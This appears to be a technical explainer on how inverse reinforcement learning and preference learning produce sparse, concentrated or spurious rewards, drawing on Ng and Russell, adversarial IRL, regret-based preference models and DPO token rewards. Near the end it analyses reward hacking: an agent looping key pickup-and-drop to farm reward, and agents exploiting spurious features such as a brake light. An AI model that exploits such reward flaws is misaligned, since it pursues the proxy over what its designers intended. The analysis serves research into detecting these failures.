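Their sum is 2.71R(goal) − 0.81R(s2) − 0.9R(s1) − R(s0). Moving R(s2) below zero therefore gains 0.81 per unit in margin and costs λ per unit in penalty. If λ is below 0.81, the move pays, and it goes on paying all the way to the bound. If λ is above 0.81, even a tiny move loses, so R(s2) stays at exactly 0. With R_max = 1, the programme gives these rewards:

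| λ | s0 | s1 | s2 | goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.81 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.81 to 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the squares of the rewards would not do this, because it barely penalizes a small move away from zero. With λ = 1.5, a squared penalty gives 0.90 at the goal and −0.27, −0.30 and −0.33 in the other states. In larger problems, the next-best action can change as R changes, so the states no longer separate this neatly. The L1 penalty still has the same kink at zero.

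The last row of the table is an example of a general threshold. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, Vaidyanath explains that the best reward is zero everywhere when λ is above some value λ₀, and is bounded away from the all-zero reward when λ is below it. Vaidyanath concludes that the best λ is just below λ₀. On the chain, that choice gives the goal-only reward.

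Ng and Russell tested the programme on a five-by-five grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, describes an agent that travels from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, with a 30% chance that each move goes in a random direction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces the original plots, in which the true reward is on a single square and the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ grows. The re-implementation also recovered a close approximation to the true reward. But since the true reward was sparse, this experiment can't show whether the method detects sparsity or imposes it.

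When the observer has to estimate the effects of actions from data, Ng and Russell's programme can also return a reward that does not make the demonstrated policy optimal under the true dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each. The programme often failed even with many samples, probably because it allows margins of exactly zero, which a small estimation error can turn negative. Komanduru and Honorio instead minimised the L1 norm while requiring every margin to be at least 1, and with enough samples this method succeeded almost every time.

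Their version also excludes the all-zero reward, but a small L1 norm does not guarantee the fewest non-zero entries. On the chain, their rule gives 1.11 at the goal and −0.1 in s0, for an L1 norm of 1.21. Rewarding only the goal would leave one non-zero entry, but that reward would have to be 1.23, which is a larger norm.

### Zeros from missing data and from assumptions

Sometimes the demonstrator has a single goal, and a sparse reward is correct. But zeros can also mean that the demonstrations contained little evidence about a state. *Gridworld navigation*, from the documentation for the econirl software package, describes a grid where every trajectory starts in one corner and heads for the goal, so the agent rarely or never visits states off that path. Methods that estimate each state separately do worse in those states because they lack data. Sharing information across states through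 features or a network avoids this problem, but the values for unvisited states are then extrapolations.

A state that the demonstrations never visit can get a large negative reward or a reward of zero, depending on the learning rule. Suppose maximum entropy IRL has a separate weight for every state. For a state with no demonstrated visits, the predicted number of visits is always higher than the demonstrated number, so without a penalty the weight keeps falling. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, a weight that starts at zero stays there as long as the predicted number of visits is below λ.

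Bayesian IRL has a similar default because it starts from a prior probability for each reward and updates it on the demonstrations. If the demonstrations hardly constrain a state, its most probable reward is the prior's peak, usually zero. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a version with a Laplacian prior among its baselines. The probability under this prior falls exponentially as |R(s)| grows, so its negative logarithm is an L1 penalty.

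Zeros can also come from an assumption common in economics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that economists' dynamic discrete choice models, which explain variation in choices by unobserved random shocks to the payoffs, are the same model as maximum-entropy IRL under suitable scaling. To identify the reward, economists often assume that they know the payoff of one "anchor" action in every state, and they typically set it to zero. This supplies the one missing number per state, but with five actions it also fixes a fifth of the reward table in advance, whatever the data show.

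Shehab and colleagues use priors that favour rewards that change rarely or need few features. Their experiments show that scarce data can make such a reward look simpler than it is. They simulated a demonstrator on a five-by-five grid whose reward changed at five random times during 50 steps. Given the exact policy, their algorithm found all five changes. It found an average of 3.5 with a million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The algorithm accepts any reward that explains the estimated policy within a margin of error. Less data widens that margin, so a reward with fewer changes is enough. The researchers present this as an advantage, and it does help avoid mistaking noise for a change in aims. But an analyst who counts changes to judge how steady someone's aims are would tend to find fewer in a smaller dataset, even if the aims were the same.

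Their prior on features applies to a matrix with one column of rewards for each time step. If every column is a mixture of two feature functions, the matrix has rank 2. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values. This drives many singular values to zero, much as an L1 penalty does to individual rewards. In a test where the demonstrator's interest shifted between a home square and a water square, the method recovered both features. On two grids with altered dynamics, the learned reward also predicted the demonstrator's behaviour better than the competing methods did.

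The number of features is easier to interpret than the features themselves. "Home" and "water" span the same set of rewards as "home plus water" and "home minus water", and the method provides no basis for choosing between the pairs. To plot recognisable features, the researchers aligned the learned features with the true ones, which an analyst of real behaviour would not have.

### Adversarial IRL and dense rewards

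Zeros usually appear in a learned reward only because of a penalty or a convention. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward that explains a maximum-entropy demonstrator. This reward is negative for every action the demonstrator takes with probability below 1, so it is non-zero almost everywhere.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extract a more useful reward by separating it from the shaping term. Their method trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a move came from the demonstrator or from the policy:

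D(s, a, s') = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g and h are neural networks, with g meant to become the reward and h the shaping potential. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the policy's, while the policy learns to make moves that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. If training reaches its ideal end point, the policy matches the demonstrator's and D is ½ everywhere, so f = log π(a|s).

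For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a state-only reward r and deterministic moves, log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s') − h(s')]

The left side depends only on the current state, so the right side must be the same for every state the agent can reach from it in one move. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one move from the same state. If a series of links connects every pair of states, V − h equals the same constant k in every state, so g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k, and the method has recovered the reward up to a constant.

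Even a simple environment can leave some states unlinked. Suppose an agent moves one square at a time around a chessboard and cannot wait. Every move changes the colour of its square, so links only connect squares of the same colour. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 on every white square and subtracting 0.9 on every black one raises the return of every plan that starts on a white square by exactly 1 and doesn't change the return of plans that start on a black square. This pattern has no effect on the agent's behaviour, so the learned reward may contain it. An agent that can wait would then have a reason to stay on a white square.

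According to Kang, the guarantee requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, enough coverage of linked states, and training that reaches the exact end point. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different test, based on the rank of the environment's transition matrix. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that some environments have the required links but fail the rank test, and that separation fails in them. The algebra above shows that this can happen only when one of its assumptions does not hold exactly.

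Fu and colleagues found that policies could use the learned rewards to adapt to substantially changed dynamics, and that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones. The results were much worse in the EPIC maze experiment, where both adversarial rewards were far from the true one. Even perfect separation would not make a sparse reward look sparse, because the unknown constant turns every true zero into the same non-zero number. An analyst would have to subtract the most common value before looking for a goal.

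### The assumed horizon

The discount factor that the observer assumes affects which entries are zero, even when the demonstrator's policy stays the same. If the observer of the chain assumes γ = 0.5, the coefficients in the sum of margins become 1.75 for the goal, −0.25 for s2, −0.5 for s1 and −1 for s0. A penalty of λ = 2, which gave the goal-only reward at γ = 0.9, now makes every entry zero. At λ = 0.7, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the number of non-zero entries from four to two.

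At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state, so moving forward is strictly better than waiting only if each state on the chain has a higher reward than the one before. With a reward only at the goal, the agent is indifferent between moving forward and waiting in s0 and s1, so the observer needs a denser reward to explain the whole route.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless argue for assuming a discount factor below the true one when demonstrations are scarce. They bound the value lost by following the learned policy, with probability at least 1 − δ:

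loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] √(log(|S||Π_γ| / 2δ) / 2N) + (γ₀ − γ)R_max / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

γ₀ is the demonstrator's discount factor and γ the assumed one. N is the number of demonstrated state–action pairs, |S| the number of states, and |Π_γ| the number of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward. Raising γ increases the first term, the error from fitting limited data, and reduces the second, the error from planning over too short a horizon. The best choice can therefore lie between 0 and γ₀. The researchers chose γ by cross-validation in four tasks, using both Ng and Russell's programme and maximum entropy IRL, and the results supported the analysis.

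The bound is a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100R_max. The argument also holds only if |Π_γ| grows with γ, which depends on the set of candidate rewards. If any reward over states and actions is allowed, every deterministic policy is already optimal for some reward at γ = 0. The theorem concerns how well the learned policy performs, so the γ that predicts behaviour best may not give the most faithful reward.

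### Does a sparse reward mean few concerns?

A single non-zero entry in the learned reward does not by itself show that the demonstrator cares about only one thing. The inputs to Ng and Russell's programme are the policy, the dynamics and the chosen settings, so it returns the same goal-only reward for someone who likes the goal and for someone who dislikes the other three states. Similarly, in an example from Shehab and colleagues, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

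Lowering λ until the zeros disappear doesn't settle the question either, because at λ = 0 the margin term pushes every state's reward to its bound. Checking how far each reward can move while the demonstrated policy stays optimal is more informative. On the chain, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 at the goal and 0 in s0 and s1, the reward in s2 can be anything from −1 to 1, so its learned value of zero is weak evidence of what the demonstrator thinks of s2.

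A zero in the learned reward is stronger evidence that the demonstrator doesn't care about something when they had opportunities to show that they did. For example, if a walker crosses puddles as readily as dry ground, even where a detour would take almost no effort, a zero reward for puddles is good evidence that the walker doesn't mind them. The reward for puddles should also stay at zero under a different sparsity penalty and any plausible discount factor. If the reward is sparse over features, what each feature measures also needs checking, because a single feature called "comfort" may combine speed, noise and temperature.

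For an agent trained on the learned reward, a zero means specifically that being in that state earns nothing in itself. The state can still be valuable as a step toward a rewarded one. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the chain's four states have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, so even the states with zero reward are useful to an optimal agent. If a state got its zero because no demonstrator went there, the agent will treat it as harmless.

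### Which kind of sparsity slows learning

Sparse rewards can also be hard to learn from, and how hard depends on the kind of sparsity. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analysed an agent that chooses a series of velocities to reach a target. The agent receives a bonus based on how close it finishes to the target, minus a penalty for moving fast. A narrow target makes the reward spatially sparse, which corresponds to sparsity over states. The reward is also temporally sparse because it depends mainly on the final position, so the agent must work out how each step contributed.

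When the agent starts far from the target, learning time grows roughly exponentially with the square of the distance. By the paper's formula, starting six target widths away takes almost 9,000 times as long as starting four widths away. The width here includes the spread of the agent's random exploration. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. Temporal sparsity only adds a later, comparatively quick phase in which an agent that already reaches the target straightens its path.

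The agent can avoid this slowdown by exploring more widely when it is far away and narrowing its search as it improves. Learning time then grows only with the cube of the distance. Shaping a goal-only reward could also help, as in the distance version of the chain.

Vastola and Rajan's agent chooses all its moves at the start, and each step has its own parameters, so an early move never changes which choices are available later. Temporal sparsity could do much more harm in a task where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door.

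## Why rewards learned from preferences concentrate on a few time steps

Suppose someone watches two clips and prefers the one in which the agent picks up a key, walks to a door and opens it. This preference is evidence about the clip's total reward, but the learner still has to divide that total among the steps, a problem called credit assignment. It could reward picking up the key, opening the door or every step along the way. Some learned reward functions put nearly all the reward on one or two steps, while others spread it almost evenly, even though the same loss function produced them.

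### Shared steps cancel

Suppose a person chooses segment A over segment B, and the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice probability p. Raising the reward of any one step in A by a small amount lowers the loss by 1 − p times that amount, and raising the reward of any step in B increases the loss at the same rate. Each comparison therefore pushes the rewards of all steps in the chosen segment up equally and those in the other segment down equally, regardless of which moment decided the person's choice.

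If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these pushes combine into a single update to the weights w:

change in w ∝ (1 − p)(Φ_A − Φ_B)

Φ_A sums each feature over the steps of A. A feature with the same total in both segments gets no update.

Take the segments (a, b, goal) and (a, b, c), where each state has its own weight and all the weights start at zero. The person prefers the first. States a and b occur once in each segment, so they cancel, and only the goal and c change. With a learning rate of 1, the first few updates are:

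| Updates | a | b | goal | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.87 |

If 95% of people choose the first segment, the weights settle at 1.47 for the goal and −1.47 for c, where the model predicts that same percentage. The winning segment's rewards are then 0, 0 and 1.47, so all of its reward falls on the last step.

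The rewards for a and b are zero only because they started at zero. If both had started at 5, they would still be 5. Learning anything about a would require the person to compare segments that differ in it, such as (a, b, c) and (d, b, c). The even split between the goal and c is also arbitrary, since the comparison constrains only their difference.

When two segments have no steps in common, one comparison produces no spike. If (a, b, goal) beats (d, e, f), the first update raises the rewards of a, b and the goal by 0.5 each. A spike can still form over many comparisons. If a and b appear in losing segments about as often as in winning ones, their updates roughly cancel, while the reward of a goal that appears only in winning segments keeps rising. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the reward for similar-looking states, so the cancellation is exact only when the network's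 inputs are identical.

### How the learner divides a total

Comparisons often determine a segment's total reward but not how it is divided among the time steps. Suppose the rewards for three steps must add up to 6 and the learner can set each one freely. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares, gives 2, 2, 2, because the squares add up to 12, compared with 36 for 6, 0, 0. The L1 penalty from the previous section is 6 for both of these and for any other split without negative numbers, such as 1, 2, 3, so it doesn't favour a spike. Without any penalty, gradient descent from zero arrives at 2, 2, 2 because it changes all three rewards equally.

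The result changes when the penalty applies to feature weights. Suppose one feature, "moving", equals 1 on all three steps, and another, "at the goal", equals 1 only on the last. A weight of 2 on "moving" produces a total of 6, and so does a weight of 6 on "at the goal". An L1 penalty is lower for the first solution, which is sparse over features but flat over time. An L2 penalty gives weights of 1.8 on "moving" and 0.6 on "at the goal", so the rewards are 1.8, 1.8 and 2.4. Both penalties favor "moving" because a feature that occurs often needs a smaller weight to produce the same total.

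Flat rewards also occur in practice. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard reward network to comparisons of simulated robot-arm behaviour. The learned reward hardly varied within a segment where the robot closes a box, although the true reward varied. In a task where the robot unplugs a peg, more than 40% of the steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the network gave most steps a reward near 0.4 or 0.5.

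The loss pushes the totals of two segments apart less strongly as the preferred one's lead grows, with the push falling from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.27 at a difference of 1 and 0.05 at a difference of 3. Gao and colleagues overstate this when they explain the pattern by saying that the loss stops separating the segments once the preferred one has the higher total. A better explanation is that the push is equal for every step and a small difference in totals is enough. In a 50-step segment, a lead of 3 gives 95% confidence, which is only 0.06 per step if spread evenly. The segments were also random samples of continuous motion, so few steps would have matched closely enough to cancel.

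### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The derivation so far assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this sum the *partial return* and argue that people judge clips by something else. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the first clip.

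Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones. When actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

V* is the highest return available from a state. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model keeps the logistic formula but replaces each clip's partial return with its negative regret. This gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the clip of the agent walking towards the goal.

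When outcomes depend on chance, the model defines the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. This definition excludes luck, so a suboptimal action has positive regret even in a clip where it happens to turn out well.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which they drove a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. The volunteers then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

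The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, where guessing would score 0.69. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The regret model was better, but it still left much of people's behaviour unexplained. It assumes that people can recognise the best route, but the game was hard enough that the volunteers often couldn't have known it.

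The choice of model also affected the rewards learned from these answers. With about 20 to 90 training preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than moving at random.

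### When the learned reward is an advantage

If people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the fitted function isn't a reward in the usual sense. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps of −A*(s, a), where

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

is the *optimal advantage*. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one. The training procedure looks for a function whose sums over clips explain the preferences, and here the advantage is that function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out the consequences.

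The advantage can be highly concentrated even when the true reward is not. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every minute of driving, and a wrong turn onto a motorway adds ten minutes to the trip. The advantage is −10 at the wrong turn, because it includes all ten extra minutes, and 0 throughout the detour if the driver takes the fastest route from there. An analyst who mistook the learned advantage function for a reward would conclude that the driver hates that junction and doesn't mind the extra driving.

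On the four-state chain used earlier, shaping the reward with the optimal value gives the advantage, which is non-zero only for mistakes. This suggests a second cause of concentration, which doesn't depend on shared steps. When a competent agent makes one serious mistake, a reward that accurately fits regret-based preferences puts almost all of that segment's total on the mistake.

Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in the environment where people gave their preferences, whatever discount factor is applied to it. No action earns more than 0 and the best action in each state earns exactly 0, so a policy that always takes the best action gets the highest possible return. An agent doesn't need to plan, because it can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state. But the advantage depends on the consequences each action had in that environment.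 If a bridge on the best route later closes, the function still gives 0 for the turn that leads to it.

The most important errors in a learned advantage affect when the agent stops. Comparing clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step, so the learned advantage of the best action in a state may be 0.2 or −0.2 when it should be 0. If some loop of moves has a positive total, an agent that doesn't discount can repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when the true reward favours continuing.

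Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared an agent that chose the action with the highest learned advantage with one that treated the same function as a reward and maximised its sum. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total and whether the true optimal policy ends the episode together correctly predicted which agent did better.

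A partial remedy is to let some clips run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each step after it. If the episode ends after the first step of a three-step clip, adding a constant to the reward for ordinary steps changes the clip's total by less than it changes the total of a full clip. This moved the best action's value closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Despite these errors, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. This may help explain why methods based on partial return work well even though people don't seem to judge clips by partial return.

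### Choosing the allocation on purpose

Since comparisons of segments don't single out the important steps, some methods add a rule that does. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

segment score = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

The network computes a reward r̂ₜ and a weight wₜ for each step t. The reward can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight comes from an attention layer and depends on the whole segment, and the weights add up to 1. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the weights spiked when the robot turned towards the goal in a successful segment and when it flipped over in a failed one.

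These spikes are easy to misread because Kim and colleagues train the agent on r̂ₜ alone, without the weights. The preference data constrain only the weighted sum, so a step with weight 0.5 and reward 2 contributes as much to the sum as one with weight 0.1 and reward 10. But the agent receives five times as much reward for the second step. A plot of the weights therefore shows how the model predicts choices rather than what the agent is optimising, which is r̂ₜ.

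The method did well in the mazes, where agents trained on comparisons the researchers labelled themselves scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a standard reward network and 59 for the benchmark's own reward. On robot-arm tasks the gain was small, from 73% to 75%. The human labels often disagreed with labels computed by adding up the benchmark's rewards, since people considered things like the direction the robot was facing. Regret would explain these disagreements too, because a robot facing the right way is in a better position when the clip ends.

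This method is flexible partly because its reward can depend on history. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) takes a related approach based on multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items and the model has to infer what each item contributed. In this paper, the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps. Memory is useful when, say, a door matters only to an agent that has already picked up the key. It also makes the division of credit even less certain, because by the last step the network has processed the whole segment and could assign the entire total to that step. When Kim and colleagues adapted the network from this work to preferences, it scored 24 in the mazes, so memory without the weights helped little there.

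Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take their weights from a transformer trained on a different task, predicting what happens next. Each step's weight is the attention the transformer pays to it when predicting later steps. They multiply a segment's predicted total reward by these weights to get a target for each step, and penalise the reward network when its rewards differ from the targets. If the total is 6 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the targets are 0.6, 0.6 and 4.8. All the targets in a segment have the same sign as its total, so they can't represent a good step followed by a bad one, although the preference loss can move the network's rewards away from them.

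With simulated preferences, this raised the average normalised success rate on robot-arm tasks from 0.56 to 0.66. Dividing the total evenly did about as well as using no rule, which suggests that the attention weights contained useful information. But making those weights much more uneven barely changed performance. An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that the spikes in its reward have the right height. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the steps useful for predicting the future may not be the ones that matter to a particular person.

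Gao and colleagues use an expert demonstration instead. For each step in a segment, they find the distance d to the most similar step in the demonstration and set

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ)

These weights then go into the Bradley–Terry model. With τ = 0.7, the value that worked best, steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. A very large τ makes the weights equal and restores the usual method.

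One demonstration and 200 simulated preferences raised success on the box-closing task from 2% to 41%. With 200 human preferences the method reached 56%, while Preference Transformer reached 19%. The learned rewards also rose and fell much more like the true ones. These gains come partly from the extra information in the demonstration, which shows the robot how to succeed. In losing segments, training pushes rewards down most at the steps most like the expert's, because the formula gives those steps the largest weights. The reward for a mistake unlike anything in the demonstration hardly changes. The method relies on expert-like steps appearing often enough in winning segments to make up for this.

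### Token rewards in direct preference optimisation

Language-model developers face the same problem with tokens. The usual training procedure assigns a reward of 0 to every token except the last, which receives the reward model's score for the whole response. The procedure puts this spike at the end regardless of which parts of the response were good or bad.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and gives every token a reward implicitly. It starts from the usual objective of maximising the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before this training. The best policy for that objective is

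π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the Z term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO puts the model being trained in place of π* and fits it directly to the preferences. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum, with one term for each token:

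r̂ₜ = β[log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

Here y₍<ₜ₎ is the response so far. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a reward of 0.07, and one whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005 has a reward of −0.46.

Under ideal training, these numbers behave like advantages. If each token had a true reward r, DPO's token reward would be r plus the value of the text up to and including that token, minus the value of the text before it. This is potential shaping without a discount. Suppose the correct answer to a question is no, and a response starts with "Yes" and goes on to justify it. Most of the penalty can fall on "Yes", while the tokens of the justification get rewards near zero because they follow naturally from it.

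The formula also limits where a positive spike can appear. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token's reward can't exceed −β log π_ref. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.46 for a token that the reference model gave a probability of 0.01, but only 0.001 for one it gave 0.99. A word can be essential to a good answer and still have almost no reward if the reference model was already almost certain to write it.

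Cancellation also works differently in text. If two responses start with the same tokens, those tokens have identical contexts, so their rewards cancel exactly. After the first difference, the contexts differ, so even identical words can have different rewards. For example, in "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the rewards for everything before the city cancel, but the rewards for the full stops may not.

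### Extreme tokens, uniform sums and changing ranks

Two papers appear to disagree about how DPO distributes credit. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared a language model's token probabilities before and after DPO training. They averaged the change for each vocabulary item and found that a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference, made this share larger. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO treats all tokens as equally important and may not emphasise the few that matter.

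The two claims are compatible because DPO's formula adds up the token rewards with equal weights ("uniform"), but the fitted rewards themselves can be very unequal ("extreme"). Liu and colleagues' averages also don't show which positions in a response matter, because a word that is decisive in one answer and irrelevant in a hundred others will have an average near zero.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy uses cancellation. They have a language model edit the losing response just enough to fix its faults, then train on the edited and original versions, which differ in only a few places. They also give extra weight to the tokens that differ, especially those to which the model being trained assigns low probability. They found that the first token of a faulty passage tended to have a low probability and the following tokens much higher ones. This is what one would expect if a mistake depends mostly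 on how a passage starts, although these are probabilities under the trained model, not DPO's token rewards.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured token rewards at 15 points during training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 comparisons and a set of 200 test examples. Tokens were ranked by the size of their reward, ignoring the sign. The top fifth early in training and the top fifth late in training overlapped by only 56%. Two unrelated sets of that size would overlap by about 20%, so the early ranking partly predicted the late one, but nearly half of the tokens in the top fifth changed.

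Zhao and colleagues also report that the rankings became steadily more similar to the final one, which they interpret as the reward settling down. But similarity to the final ranking has to reach 100% at the last checkpoint, so its rise doesn't show that the ranking would have stayed the same with more training. In their experiments, token rewards fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain about the next word (a rank correlation of 0.86), so a large token reward may be partly noise.

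The paper's method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's reward by a weight that a small network computes from the size of that reward and the reference model's uncertainty. The weights keep changing during training. In a separate run, the top fifth of tokens by weight early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the top fifth at the end. This figure describes the added weights, not DPO's own rewards. On one 8-billion-parameter model, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for a version that fixed the weights early. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, its score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

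The result supports updating the weights during training, but it doesn't show that the highly weighted tokens are the ones people care about. Reward models chose the preferred responses in Zhao and colleagues' data, and GPT-4 scored the responses in the data that Liu and colleagues used. Neither team asked people which words decided their choice.

### Reading a spike

Suppose a learned reward gives 0 for picking up the key, 0 for walking to the door and 6 for opening it, which ends the episode. Without discounting, shaping with a potential of 4 for holding the key changes these rewards to 4, 0 and 2. Both versions total 6 for a completed trip and rank all policies the same way, so a spike at the door is not evidence that people value opening the door more than picking up the key.

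Clips that stop just after the agent picks up the key would distinguish the two versions, because the versions give totals of 0 and 4 at that point. But the answers would still be ambiguous, because someone who judges by regret may prefer a clip in which the agent picks up the key to one in which it walks past, even if they only want the door open.

The spike shows where the agent receives reward, but whether it is harmless depends on the rewards at the steps around it. Under true shaping, the agent would lose the 4 if it dropped the key. If nobody compared clips in which the agent drops it, the data don't constrain the reward for doing so, and the learner may leave it at 0. The agent could then pick up and drop the key forever, receiving 4 each time. An analyst can check for this by adding up the learned rewards around the loop. A total of zero is consistent with shaping, while a positive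 total gives the agent an incentive to keep repeating the loop instead of opening the door.

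## How a learned reward comes to differ from the intended objective

A learned reward can be wrong even when people answer every comparison correctly, because the comparisons may leave out an important case. For example, the reward may favour picking up and dropping a key. More systematic errors arise when the reward relies on a feature that only correlates with the behaviour people like, or when the learner assumes a wrong model of how people choose. An agent that optimises the reward then tends to find the remaining errors.

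### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

In a standard example of *causal confusion* from research on imitation, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from recordings can predict braking very well from the light, since a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the network may never start braking.

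The same confusion can affect a learned reward. Suppose people comparing driving clips prefer those in which the car stops for pedestrians. The brake light is on in those clips, so a reward for turning on the light fits their answers as well as a reward for sparing pedestrians, and an agent could earn the former by braking on an empty road. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for this. Here the reward itself is wrong, unlike in CoinRun, where the game's reward was right but the agent pursued something else. The gridworld reward that Michaud and colleagues studied has the same fault, since it was high whenever no goal block was visible.

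A reward learned from preferences can give weight to a feature that merely accompanies the intended one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys, where every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. Suppose the reward is one weight times size plus another times redness. Large and red each count as 1, and small and blue as 0. The preference loss then depends only on the sum of the weights, and gradient descent starting from zero raises both equally. When the large red box's reward is 4 higher than the small blue one's, each weight is 2. A large blue box and a small red one would then get the same reward, although the robot should choose the large one.

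If redness is recorded as 2 instead of 1, the weights that produce the same lead are 0.8 for size and 1.6 for colour. The small red box then scores 3.2 and the large blue one 0.8. The model gave the person's choice a probability of 98% in training, but it gives the larger box only 8% when the colours are swapped.

### High accuracy, failing robots

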